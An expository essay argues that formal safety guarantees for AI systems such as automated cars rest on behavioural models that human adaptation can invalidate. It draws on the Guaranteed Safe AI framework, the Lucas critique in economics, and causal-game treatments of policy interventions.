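# When an AI system's own actions invalidate its model of human behaviour

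## What a safety guarantee assumes about people

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim, based on a proof or a computed bound on probability, that the system will stay within stated limits when it is in use. To produce one, engineers need a mathematical description of the world in which the system acts, and for most systems of any consequence that world includes people. Engineers usually describe people by measuring how they behaved before the system arrived. Once the system is running, people learn what it does and adjust, so even measurements that were accurate may no longer describe them. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's argument that relationships which hold under one government policy can break down under another. A related body of theory in machine learning is called performative prediction.

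### World model, specification and verifier

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit account of what a strong guarantee would consist of. It argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, and that such a system should have a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

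Under the definition in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a guarantee can be a formal proof covering all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. The definition is stricter about the world model, which should represent "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

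An automated car shows how the components fit together. Suppose it travels along a motorway at 50 km/h, keeping its lane and its distance from the car ahead. Occasionally, a human driver in the next lane cuts in front of it. If the driver leaves plenty of room, the car slows down and reopens the gap, but if the driver leaves very little and then brakes hard, no controller can stop the car in time.

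One real specification is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions under which authorities approve automated lane-keeping systems. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. At 50 km/h, a passenger car under automated control must stay at least 20.8 metres behind the vehicle in front, a gap of 1.5 seconds. It must avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes with full force, unless that vehicle cut in at less than the minimum distance. It must also avoid a vehicle that is cutting in, but only if that vehicle holds a steady speed slower than the car's, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision exceeds v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this comes to about 1.2 seconds, or just under 12 metres. The regulation acknowledges that outside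 these conditions the system might not fully minimise the risk. An annex separates preventable from unpreventable cases by simulating a "competent and careful" human driver.

For a verifier at work, Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car following a published set of driving rules, known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, never runs into the car ahead. Their world model consists of two cars on a line, the equations of motion, and limits on how hard each car can accelerate and brake. The rules turn on a safe distance:

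s = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2k − v₂² / 2K (or zero, if this is negative)

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car, v₂ the speed of the leading car, ρ the follower's reaction time, a the maximum acceleration, k the braking the follower is certain to apply, and K the hardest braking the leader is capable of. The formula takes the distance the follower needs to stop if it accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes, and subtracts the distance in which the leader can stop. While the gap is at least s, both cars may do anything within their limits. When it is smaller, the follower must brake. The proof shows that at every step the follower could stop behind the point where the leader could stop.

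This result is strong because it holds for every sequence of accelerations and brakings the leading driver might choose within the limits, so nobody has to predict that driver. But it assumes that the two cars start at least s apart. With a reaction time of half a second and plausible values for the rest (a = 2, k = 6 and K = 8 metres per second squared), s at 50 km/h is about 13.6 metres. A driver who cuts in eight metres ahead starts a new episode in which that assumption is false. The automated car will probably still avoid a collision, since few people cut in and then brake as hard as they can, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

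So a guarantee about collisions on a real motorway needs a statement of how often drivers cut in and how much room they leave, which physics cannot supply. That statement is a *behavioural model*, the part of the world model that describes what people do in each situation. As a hypothetical example, if drivers cut in once every ten kilometres, and one cut-in in 100,000 leaves too little room, the car meets a dangerous cut-in once every million kilometres. Any failure rate the verifier certifies depends on that figure. The industry already writes down assumptions of this kind. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, maintains a standard, amended in 2025, that sets out a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios for developers of automated-driving safety models to consider.

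### A conditional claim

Every guarantee of this type has the same form: policy π meets the specification relative to world model M. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions in every situation. A self-driving car's policy might include always giving way to a driver who cuts in, and braking gently to let one in would be a single *action*. Other drivers can see an action as it happens, but they have to learn the policy from experience or from what other people say.

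Dalrymple and colleagues put this formally. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model M takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, ψ(π, M), which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

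Nothing in this calculation compares M with an actual road. The paper's informal definition requires modelling all relevant future effects, but its formal definition omits this requirement. The omission seems hard to avoid, since no proof inside a model can establish that the model is true. Engineers who verify physical machines are familiar with this limit. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) puts it, a safety proof carries over to the machine only to the extent that the model is adequate. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Verification in this sense cannot settle whether real drivers behave as M describes.

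If M is wrong about drivers, the conditional claim is still true, but it is no longer a reason to believe that the car is safe. The car may still be safe for reasons nobody has proved.

### The problem in symbols

Behavioural data always come from a time when some policy, called the *baseline policy* π₀, was in force. For cut-ins, the baseline is usually how human drivers behave. According to *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026), engineers typically calibrate the safety margins of automated cars on the gaps that drivers accept in front of other human drivers. The human drivers being cut in on sometimes sound the horn or speed up to keep someone out, but automated cars generally do neither.

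Write b(π) for the way people behave once they have had time to learn policy π, and b̂ for the behavioural model that engineers estimate from their data. Since the data come from the baseline, b̂ is an estimate of b(π₀). The verifier then establishes that

ψ(π, M with b̂) lies in the permissible range,

whereas safety on the road depends on whether

ψ(π, M with b(π)) lies in the permissible range.

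To get from one to the other requires the premise that b̂ describes b(π) well enough. For a single quantity, such as the rate of dangerous cut-ins, the error in that premise splits into two parts:

b(π) − b̂ = [b(π) − b(π₀)] + [b(π₀) − b̂]

The bracket on the right is ordinary estimation error, which will shrink with more data. The bracket on the left is *adaptation*, the change in people's decision rules because the policy they face has changed. Baseline data, however plentiful, provides no information about the size of this change, so a model that fits its data perfectly can still have a large adaptation error.

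With the invented numbers, if drivers learn that the automated car always gives way, they might cut in twice as often, with three times the share of cut-ins leaving too little room. The car would then meet six dangerous cut-ins per million kilometres instead of one. Each step of the proof would still be valid, but its premise about drivers would be false. There is evidence for a change in this direction. Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers typically leave smaller gaps when they cut in ahead of Waymo's automated cars than ahead of human-driven ones. How much this changes the rate of the most dangerous cut-ins is a separate empirical question.

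The search for a provably safe policy can leave less reason to trust b̂, the model of human behaviour. Suppose a first version of the car fails verification, and its engineers make it more cautious, with longer gaps and earlier braking. The revised policy does better against b̂, but it also differs more from anything drivers had encountered when the data were collected, and it gives them more to exploit.

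The formal definition has a related difficulty. Its world model takes a state and an action as inputs, but not the policy. If the state contains only positions and speeds, the model cannot represent drivers behaving differently because they know what sort of car this is. The definition allows modellers to add drivers' expectations to the state, but they would then need to know how those expectations form.

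### What the framework's authors say about adaptation

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the issue themselves, using the same example to criticise testing. They write that if an automated car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, one can conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles in the same operating conditions. (This is a little loose, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one.) They add that this assessment might no longer hold if human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. They cite a survey of what drivers said they would do, so in 2024 this was a conjecture about behaviour on the road.

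They argue that developers should assume distribution shift will occur, meaning that a system in use will meet inputs that differ statistically from those in its tests. Inputs drift over long periods in any case, and in their view the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. They conclude that strong guarantees will need an explicit world model in place of test results.

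The example only half supports that conclusion. A record of a million miles and a behavioural model fitted to a million miles of driving both depend on drivers going on as before, so adaptation undermines both. The model's advantage is that the assumption is written down, where an auditor can find and dispute it. The paper makes much the same point in answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model, arguing that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is fair, but making a premise explicit doesn't make it any truer if it was estimated under π₀.

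They also suggest building the chance of error into the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million and n is 100,000, this lower bound is about 90%. But δ has to bound the model's error under the new policy. If engineers estimate δ under the old policy, and people's adaptation to the new one raises the true error probability to one in 100,000, the formula gives about 37%.

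In most of the cases the authors care about, the model has to include people. They want specifications about outcomes, such as whether anyone comes to harm, and outcomes usually depend on how people respond to the system. Their sketch of a world model for an automated car includes behaviour models for the other agents on the road, and models of humans that include their preferences and objectives. They expect to learn some of these components from data, but they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose that the model give a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and that the verifier check every one.

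As a further safeguard, they recommend monitoring the system while it runs, with a trustworthy backup that can take over if observations contradict the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a formally analysable model as they interact with their environment. Either measure should help with the car, since a sensor can detect that gaps are shrinking. But the gaps have to shrink first, and until the monitor or the learning agent has enough data on them, the car's safety guarantee is still based on how people behave towards a different kind of driver.

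## The Lucas critique: why estimated behaviour changes with policy

Economists met this problem when they advised governments. From the 1950s they built large statistical models of national economies, and by the early 1970s they were using them to compare policies. An adviser would feed two tax plans into equations fitted to past data and see which gave the better result. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such simulations could in principle provide no useful information about what the policies would do. His objection would hold even if economists knew the true equations, because a change of policy changes those equations. In the notation for the automated car, he was concerned with b(π) − b(π₀) and set aside the estimation error b(π₀) − b̂.

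Fort Knox, the vault where the US government keeps much of its gold, is a common illustration. Nobody has ever robbed it. An analyst who had only the records would find no connection between robberies and spending on guards, and might recommend dismissing the guards. The records are accurate, but they only cover how robbers behave when the vault is guarded.

### The argument, premise by premise

The standard practice that Lucas attacked starts from an equation of this form:

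yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, xₜ contains the outside influences on it, including policy, and εₜ is a random shock. The parameters θ are fixed numbers, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, economists estimate θ from past data and compute y for different future paths of x. The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same for every path.

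Lucas objects that F and θ summarise people's decision rules, such as how much households consume at a given income or how much firms invest at given prices. He assumes that these rules are the best available to people in their circumstances. The best rule depends on people's expectations, since nobody can sensibly decide whether to buy a machine without some view of future prices and taxes. Those expectations depend on how the government behaves. So when policy changes, expectations change, which changes the decision rules and therefore θ.

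Even a model with no explicit term for expectations reflects them, because the people whose behaviour it describes had expectations when economists collected the data. Anyone who holds θ fixed while changing the policy therefore assumes that people will keep expecting the old policy.

To calculate the new θ, an economist needs a theory of how expectations form. Lucas used John Muth's idea of *rational expectations*, which assumes that the probabilities people assign to future events, given the information they have, are the true ones. People with rational expectations still make mistakes, but not systematic ones that they could have corrected. This is a strong assumption, and the critique doesn't need it, because θ will change if expectations respond to policy at all, even wrongly. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) points out that rational expectations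 are one possible solution to the problem, not something the problem implies.

Lucas's simplest example is household spending. Suppose that people spend a fixed share of what they take to be their long-run income, which they estimate from a weighted average of past incomes, with recent years counting most. An economist who fits an equation to their past incomes and spending will predict their spending well. If the government then announces a permanent yearly supplement, households that believe the announcement raise their spending to its new long-run level at once. The fitted equation predicts a gradual rise, because it was estimated from a period when any increase in income might have been temporary. With plausible invented values (a discount factor of 0.95, and weights that fall by 40% for each year into the past), it predicts 43% of the true effect in the first year and 66% in the second.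 The error fades over time if the supplement is constant, but Lucas shows that it never does if the supplement grows steadily.

### A tax credit that comes and goes

One of Lucas's examples concerns investment. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how US firms' equipment purchases respond to taxes, assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment, to fight a recession wants firms to see the credit as temporary, so that they hurry to buy before it ends.

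Lucas takes the cost of capital, r, to be 14% a year and the rate at which equipment wears out, δ, to be 15% a year. The firm cares about the cost of having a machine for one year, which is the purchase price plus a year's interest, minus the machine's value at the end of the year. For a $100 machine, with no investment tax credit now or in the future, that cost is $114 − $85 = $29.

With a permanent credit of 10%, the firm pays $90. But next year everyone else can buy at that price too, so the remaining 85% of the machine is worth $76.50. The year costs $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10, and the credit saves the firm $2.90. If the firm knows that the credit will be gone next year, it still pays $90, but the rest of the machine will be worth the full $85. The year then costs $17.60, and the credit saves the firm $11.40.

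In Lucas's model the credit switches on and off at random. If it is on this year, it will be on next year with probability p. If it is off, it will come on next year with probability q. Firms know both numbers. Write c for the share of the price that the credit refunds. Per dollar of equipment, the yearly cost is then:

- (1 + r)(1 − c) − (1 − δ)(1 − pc) when the credit is on
- (1 + r) − (1 − δ)(1 − qc) when it is off

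Subtracting the first line from the second gives the fall in cost when the credit comes on:

c[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)]

In the model, the amount of capital that firms want rises in proportion as this cost falls, so the same expression measures the effect on investment. (The tax on profits scales every case equally and drops out of the comparison.) Hall and Jorgenson's method amounts to setting q = 0 and p = 1, which gives c(r + δ). For a credit that comes round often but never lasts, with q near 1 and p near 0, the expression becomes c(2 + r − δ). The ratio of the true effect to the conventional estimate is therefore

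(2 + r − δ) / (r + δ) = 1.99 / 0.29

or about 7. Lucas also gives a more realistic case, in which the credit stays off for five years on average and then lasts for one, so that q = 1/5 and p = 0. The ratio is then about 4.5. For the $100 machine and a 10% credit, the figures are:

| What firms expect | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Difference | Ratio to conventional estimate |
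|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit unlikely, but permanent once it comes | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
| On every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

The technology, the firms and the size of the credit are the same in every row, and only the rule behind the credit differs. An observer who sees the credit take effect in a single year cannot tell which rule is in force. The second column also implies that equipment is more expensive to hold when firms think a credit may be coming, even in years without one, because it will lose value if the credit arrives. So the formula compares years with and without the credit under one rule, and does not give the effect of introducing the scheme.

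These are calculations, not measurements. Lucas acknowledges that the ratio depends on firms adjusting their entire capital stock within a year, and expects realistic delays would make it somewhat smaller. It also depends on firms knowing p and q. He thought it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out which rule firms believed in when the US government introduced the actual credit in 1962, because the policy was new. Working out which rule people believe an AI system follows would be just as hard if the system were the first of its kind.

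### Why good forecasts are no evidence

Lucas repeatedly acknowledged that the models he criticised forecast the next few quarters well. If θ were fixed, this success would be a reason to trust the policy simulations, which use the same equations. But he noticed that forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, although more data should make an estimate of a constant more precise. They kept re-estimating their equations, and when an equation had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its intercept by the average error.

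All of this makes sense if θ drifts. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model in which θ takes a small random step each period. Next quarter's θ is then close to this quarter's, so a forecaster who keeps adjusting does well, but the uncertainty about θ grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. Short-term forecasts can therefore be accurate even when nothing is known about the long run. The forecasters succeeded by adjusting to fresh data on people's behaviour, but no such data exist for a policy that no government has tried. Monitoring an AI system while it runs likewise provides no data on how people would respond to actions the system has not tried.

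Lucas also argues that θ can move too quickly for a simulation to be even roughly right for the first year or so, because some policies shift behaviour immediately. If a government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, households that look ahead will keep up their spending and save less, so the share of disposable income that they spend jumps at once.

The case that mattered most at the time was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Forecasting models suggested that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's account, sellers see the price of their own product before they know what has happened to prices in general. When their price rises, they cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown or everything has become more expensive, so they produce a little more.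 Output therefore depends on surprises:

output = normal output + a × (inflation − expected inflation)

When inflation averages 2%, for example, people expect 2%, and the data show a stable relation between inflation and output. If the government raises the average to 6%, people come to expect 6%, and output returns to normal. The slope a also depends on policy. When the general price level becomes more erratic, sellers treat a rise in their own price as weaker evidence of higher demand for their product, so a falls.

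### Older versions and Keynesian replies

Lucas wrote that little in his essay was new, and Goutsmedt and colleagues agree. In 1938, Ragnar Frisch criticised Jan Tinbergen's statistical work on business cycles on similar grounds. Frisch called a relation autonomous if it would survive changes in the other relations of the economy, and thought Tinbergen had found only relations that hold while the others stay the same. Trygve Haavelmo took up the idea in 1944, comparing relations that are not autonomous to the link between a car's throttle and its top speed on a flat road, which a driver can measure precisely but which may fail if any part of the car changes. Jacob Marschak wrote in 1953 that a government predicting the effects of its decisions must allow for changes in structure, including those it causes.

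Marschak also thought that very few policies would change the structure, whereas Lucas concluded that any change of policy would. Lucas's premises support this only weakly, since they imply that θ will change but not by how much. Any one of the premises can also fail. Parts of F describe technology rather than decisions, and people may keep to their habits or may not notice what the government is doing.

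Franco Modigliani, one of the Keynesian economists whose models were being criticised, made the last of these points. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, he accepted that policy can change the structure of the economy, but doubted that most people know or care how fast the money supply is growing. He thought they would respond much more to news of a tax cut. Lawrence Klein, who had built some of the best-known models, wanted to ask consumers and firms directly what they expected, and to add equations that explained their answers. Modellers could then keep estimating behaviour from data, and could measure the size of the response instead of deducing it. But people answer surveys while the existing policy is in force, so the modeller still has to know how their answers would change under another.

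Other Keynesians disputed that the 1970s had proved Lucas right. US inflation reached 12% at the end of 1974 and unemployment 9% soon after, and many economists took the simultaneous rise as proof. Klein found that one of the large models, given a sharp rise in food or fuel prices, also produced inflation and unemployment together. Alan Blinder argued that the Phillips curve fitted well again once economists included oil prices, and that there was no evidence its other coefficients had shifted. Otto Eckstein ranked changes of policy regime among the minor sources of forecasting error. If they were right, the 1970s are weak evidence for the critique, and the old equations remain usable for explaining that decade. But their results don't show that a government could have kept unemployment down indefinitely by keeping inflation up, which would have required people to go on expecting low inflation.

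### How far estimated relations have shifted

Stanley Fischer remarked in 1983 that the critique had triumphed without any detailed empirical support. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, went through every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. They and others, including Carlo Favero and David Hendry, used tests for super exogeneity. The researcher first looks for a date when the behaviour of a policy variable changed, then checks whether the equation describing people's response also changed. If the policy variable's behaviour changed but the equation did not, the response was invariant to that particular change of policy. Ericsson and Irons tested the demand for money in the United Kingdom in this way and concluded that the critique did not hold there. They report similar results from numerous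 other studies.

*Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) compared two kinds of small model on US data from 1966 to 1997. In backward-looking models, the kind Lucas warned against, inflation and output depend on their own past values and on past interest rates. Forward-looking models include explicit rational expectations and "deep" parameters, such as preferences, which economists hoped would stay the same under any policy. The most important policy change in the period came in October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve adopted new operating procedures under its new chairman, Paul Volcker.

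The backward-looking model passed tests of stability across that date and other known changes, with p-values between 0.19 and 0.66. The simple forward-looking model failed, with p-values below one in ten million, and a version with more flexible error terms also failed, but less badly. So the models economists had designed to withstand the critique were less stable than those designed without regard to it. However, when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at an unknown date, the backward-looking model also showed signs of one, around 1983. The simple forward-looking model also fitted the data badly to begin with, so its failure may be due more to flaws specific to that model than to rational expectations.

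Stability of this kind could mean that people don't adapt, or that they adapt too little to detect. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) distinguished between these explanations by simulating economies in which the critique was true by construction. The simulated people had rational expectations and learned of every new policy immediately. Halfway through each simulation, the central bank's rule for setting interest rates changed by about as much as researchers think the Federal Reserve's did around 1980. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and tested it for a break, with 30 years of quarterly data on each side of the policy change.

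The test reports a break 5% of the time when there is none. Across 18 combinations of model, policy change and equation, it detected the real break 6% of the time in the median case and 15.8% at most. The changes in the coefficients were also small in economic terms. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the sensitivity of output to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to about 45%.

This helps to explain why central banks could keep using backward-looking models without obvious disaster. Ignoring adaptation appears to have done only modest harm for policy changes within the range they had already tried. Neither Rudebusch nor Estrella and Fuhrer extend this conclusion to policies outside that range. The simulations also weaken the earlier evidence, because a test that usually misses real breaks provides little evidence when it finds none.

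Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argue that the standard tests are weak because they assume that the size of the random errors in the fitted equations stays the same, when a change of policy alters it as well as the coefficients. In their simulations, correcting for this raised the rate at which the test detected a break from 9% to 45% for the inflation equation and from 3% to 17% for the output equation. On US data from 1960 to 2005, the corrected tests found breaks in all of the equations, which Lubik and Surico date to 1980 for the interest-rate rule, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output.

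Policy changed first and behaviour soon after, as Lucas would predict, although other events of the early 1980s could have contributed. Part of the disagreement with Rudebusch comes from the size of the policy change. Lubik and Surico assume that before 1979 the Federal Reserve responded too weakly to inflation to anchor people's expectations at all, while Rudebusch adjusted his estimates to rule this out. When Lubik and Surico ruled it out too, the corrected test detected the break in inflation only 23% of the time.

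The dispute is about averages, such as how much inflation typically follows a given rise in output, but a safety guarantee often depends on rare events. In the motorway example, the tiny share of cut-ins that leave too little room could triple without visibly changing the average gap. Evidence that average relations are fairly stable therefore does little to help a verifier bound the probability of rare events.

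### When people already expect policy to change

Christopher Sims, and separately Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon, objected to the way Lucas posed the question. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) summarises the objection. In Lucas's thought experiment, a government changes its policy permanently. The public had thought such a change impossible, and afterwards believes that there will never be another. But people with rational expectations know that governments change their minds, so they assign probabilities to the policies they might face, and their behaviour already reflects those probabilities. An apparently new regime may be another draw from a distribution that people had already taken into account.

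Lucas's tax credit fits this description fairly well. Firms already knew q, so the regime doesn't change when the credit comes on. An economist with data from many years of that regime could estimate the credit's effect directly, without any theory of expectations, and the estimate would hold the next time. The objection therefore justifies using estimated relations for policies of a kind that people have experienced and expect to see again, but not if the probabilities themselves change or nobody had considered the new policy.

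Leeper and Zha offer a way to tell these situations apart. In their model, money growth follows either a low regime, which lasts 30 years on average, or a high regime, which lasts 10. The public sees money growth but not the regime, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which regime is in force. A central bank's action then has a direct effect, which an ordinary fitted model captures, and a further effect if it leads people to revise their beliefs about the regime. The Lucas critique concerns this further effect. Leeper and Zha call an intervention *modest* if its direct effect is within the range that people have come to regard as normal. To test this, they divide the direct effect by its usual standard deviation, and suspect that the intervention is not modest when the result approaches two.

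The persistence of a deviation matters more than its size. Suppose that monthly money growth varies around its usual level with a standard deviation of 1, and that people give a 1% probability to a looser regime in which the average is higher by 1. A single month at 3 above the usual level raises that probability to about 11%, and a few ordinary months bring it back down. Twelve consecutive months at 1 above the usual level raise it to about 80%, although none of those months is unusual on its own. Relative to the normal variation in a year's total, the single spike is 0.9 standard deviations and the run of small deviations is 3.5.

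Leeper and Zha applied their measure to the United States and found that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, yet large enough to affect its decisions. Much everyday policy analysis is therefore still usable despite the Lucas critique. A large value of the measure is only a warning, however, because people may revise their beliefs about the regime without changing their behaviour much if the two regimes are similar.

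The test is less reassuring for an AI system. Some software updates may well be modest, but a deployed policy applies the same rule in every encounter, so even a slight difference from what people are used to persists. If every car in a fleet always leaves a little more room than a human driver would, that is closer to the twelve small deviations than to the single spike. The test also requires a record of how much the policy varied while people's beliefs about it were stable, and no such record exists before a system's first deployment.

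## Reacting to an action and adapting to a policy

The models that engineers use to predict traffic are often interactive, meaning that they describe how other drivers respond to the automated car's actions. These models don't answer Lucas's objection, because drivers also adapt to the car's policy. A driver behind the car who brakes because it is braking is reacting to an action. But a driver in the next lane may cut in because cars of this kind always brake for anyone who does. That driver has adapted to a policy, and starts to move over before the car has done anything to react to.

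### What an interactive model leaves out

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) used Waymo's data to build an interactive model for questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Given the recent movements of the vehicles in a scene and a planned path for one of them, the model returns a probability distribution over the paths of another. The researchers trained it on 19 million recorded scenes. Giving the model the path one car actually took reduced its average error in predicting the other car's path by 10%.

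Another method is to simulate every vehicle. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) does this with a learned model of driver behaviour at a junction where all vehicles must stop. To see what would happen if one car hung back, the researchers replace that car's accelerations with five seconds of constant braking and let the learned model move the others.

Write s for the state of the road, a for the automated car's action and h for what the people nearby do. An interactive model then has the form

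P(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ P(s′ | s, a, h) ρ(h | s, a)

where s′ is the next state and ρ, the reaction rule, gives the probability of each human response. When the driver behind brakes because the car does, a has changed and the same ρ has produced a different h. But engineers estimated ρ while the baseline policy π₀ was in force, so its full name is ρ(h | s, a; π₀). Adaptation replaces it with ρ(h | s, a; π). Overwriting a car's accelerations changes a and leaves ρ alone, which is reasonable for one odd manoeuvre, but not for a car that will brake like this at every junction for years.

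Two policies may differ only in what the car does after somebody cuts in. A model whose only inputs are the state and the action then has to predict the same number of cut-ins for both, however detailed its description of the action. It could predict more accurately if its inputs also included the kind of car, and if its data covered many kinds whose behaviour drivers already knew.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper's example of an agent is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese usually on the right. If an experimenter moves the cheese in a single trial, the mouse has no way to know and goes right as before. If the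 cheese moves in every trial, the mouse can learn to go left. Other drivers can likewise adapt to an automated car's policy because they encounter it repeatedly, like the mouse when the cheese moves in every trial.

### Decision rules as variables

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a notation that distinguishes reacting to an action from adapting to a policy. An ordinary causal graph has arrows from causes to effects. The paper's *causal games* add the decisions and payoffs of several agents.

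The car needs a graph with four variables. N is how much a driver in the next lane needs to change lanes. C is whether that driver cuts in. B is whether the automated car brakes to give way or holds its speed. U is the driver's payoff. Arrows run from N to C, from C to B, and from N, C and B to U. No arrow runs from B to C, because the driver moves first.

So far the graph does not represent what the driver expects. Hammond and colleagues therefore turn it into a *mechanised graph*, which gives every variable an extra parent representing the rule that sets it. The driver's decision rule, Π_C, determines whether the driver cuts in at each level of need. The car's policy, Π_B, determines how often it gives way. The payoffs and the distribution of needs have their own parameters. Arrows can then run between the rules. The arrow from Π_B to Π_C represents adaptation, since the driver's best rule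 depends on the car's policy. Strategic behaviour therefore violates the usual assumption in causal modelling that the mechanisms in a graph do not influence one another.

The modeller must also say how agents choose their rules. Hammond and colleagues use a *rationality relation*, which lists the rules an agent might adopt given everyone else's rules and the payoffs. It can require the best possible response, or only a good enough one. Because the relation may permit several rules, a question about the game generally has a set of values as its answer, and a cautious verifier would have to consider all of them.

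The framework distinguishes two kinds of intervention. A *post-policy* intervention changes an ordinary variable, such as B, after the agents have settled on their rules, and no one revises their rule in response. A *pre-policy* intervention changes a rule, such as Π_B, before the agents have settled on theirs, and everyone downstream chooses again. The two differ in what people know when they decide, not in who moves first on the road.

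### One question, two answers

An example with invented payoffs shows how much this can matter. In each encounter, the driver in the next lane has an urgent need to change lanes with probability 10%, a mild need with probability 20%, and otherwise no wish to move. If the car gives way, cutting in is worth 6 to a driver with an urgent need and 2 to one with a mild need. If the car holds its speed, a driver who tries to cut in has to pull back, which is worth −4. Staying put is worth 0.

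Under the baseline policy, the car gives way half the time. An urgent driver expects ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1 from cutting in, so they cut in. A mild driver expects ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1, so they do not cut in. The engineers now consider a policy of always giving way, and ask how often the car will have to brake for someone cutting in.

| | Drivers who cut in | Car gives way | Encounters in which the car brakes |
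|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 10% | Half the time | 5% |
| New policy, post-policy answer | 10% | Always | 10% |
| New policy, pre-policy answer | 30% | Always | 30% |

The engineers get the post-policy answer by replacing the car's behaviour and keeping the drivers' old rule. They get the pre-policy answer by changing Π_B and following the arrow to Π_C. Cutting in is now worth 2 to a mild driver, so the mild drivers join the urgent ones. If the specification allows braking in at most 15% of encounters, because the car risks being hit from behind whenever it brakes, the policy passes on the post-policy answer and fails on the pre-policy one. A short road trial would also give a figure near 10%, since drivers would not have had time to learn.

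In this example adaptation comes in steps. Mild drivers start to cut in once the car gives way more than two-thirds of the time, so raising the rate from 50% to 60% has no effect on their rule, and raising it from 60% to 70% triples the number of cut-ins. The engineers also need to know the payoffs of people who never cut in at baseline. Their data show only that these drivers stayed put, which they would do for any gain below 4. (The payoffs themselves are constant here. A car that made drivers more impatient would be changing their preferences, which raises separate problems.)

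Hammond and colleagues apply their method to home insurance in the UK, where firms charged new customers less than renewing ones. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban the difference and expected customers to be better off on average. In the model, two firms learn of the ban and set new prices. Renewing customers, who paid £244 before, now pay £250 at one firm or £288 at the other, and the average customer loses about £29. A ban could plausibly backfire in this way, since a firm that must charge everyone the same has less reason to offer new customers a low price.

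However, these prices are not an equilibrium under the model's own payoffs. If nobody switches, the cheaper firm could also charge £288 and keep all its customers, since switching costs them £38. If the more expensive firm's customers switch, it could keep them by cutting its price by £1. So the example illustrates the method, but it is poor evidence about the insurance market. It also shows a practical drawback of pre-policy questions, since somebody has to work out everyone's new rules correctly.

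### Who can see the change

Both of these calculations assume that either everybody knows about a change or nobody does. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) remove this restriction. In their extension, each agent sees some of the interventions, and an intervention is *visible* to an agent who has a chance to adapt to it. To answer a question, they put the interventions in order and solve the game at each stage. They then fix the policies of the agents who will see no later interventions, and apply the next intervention.

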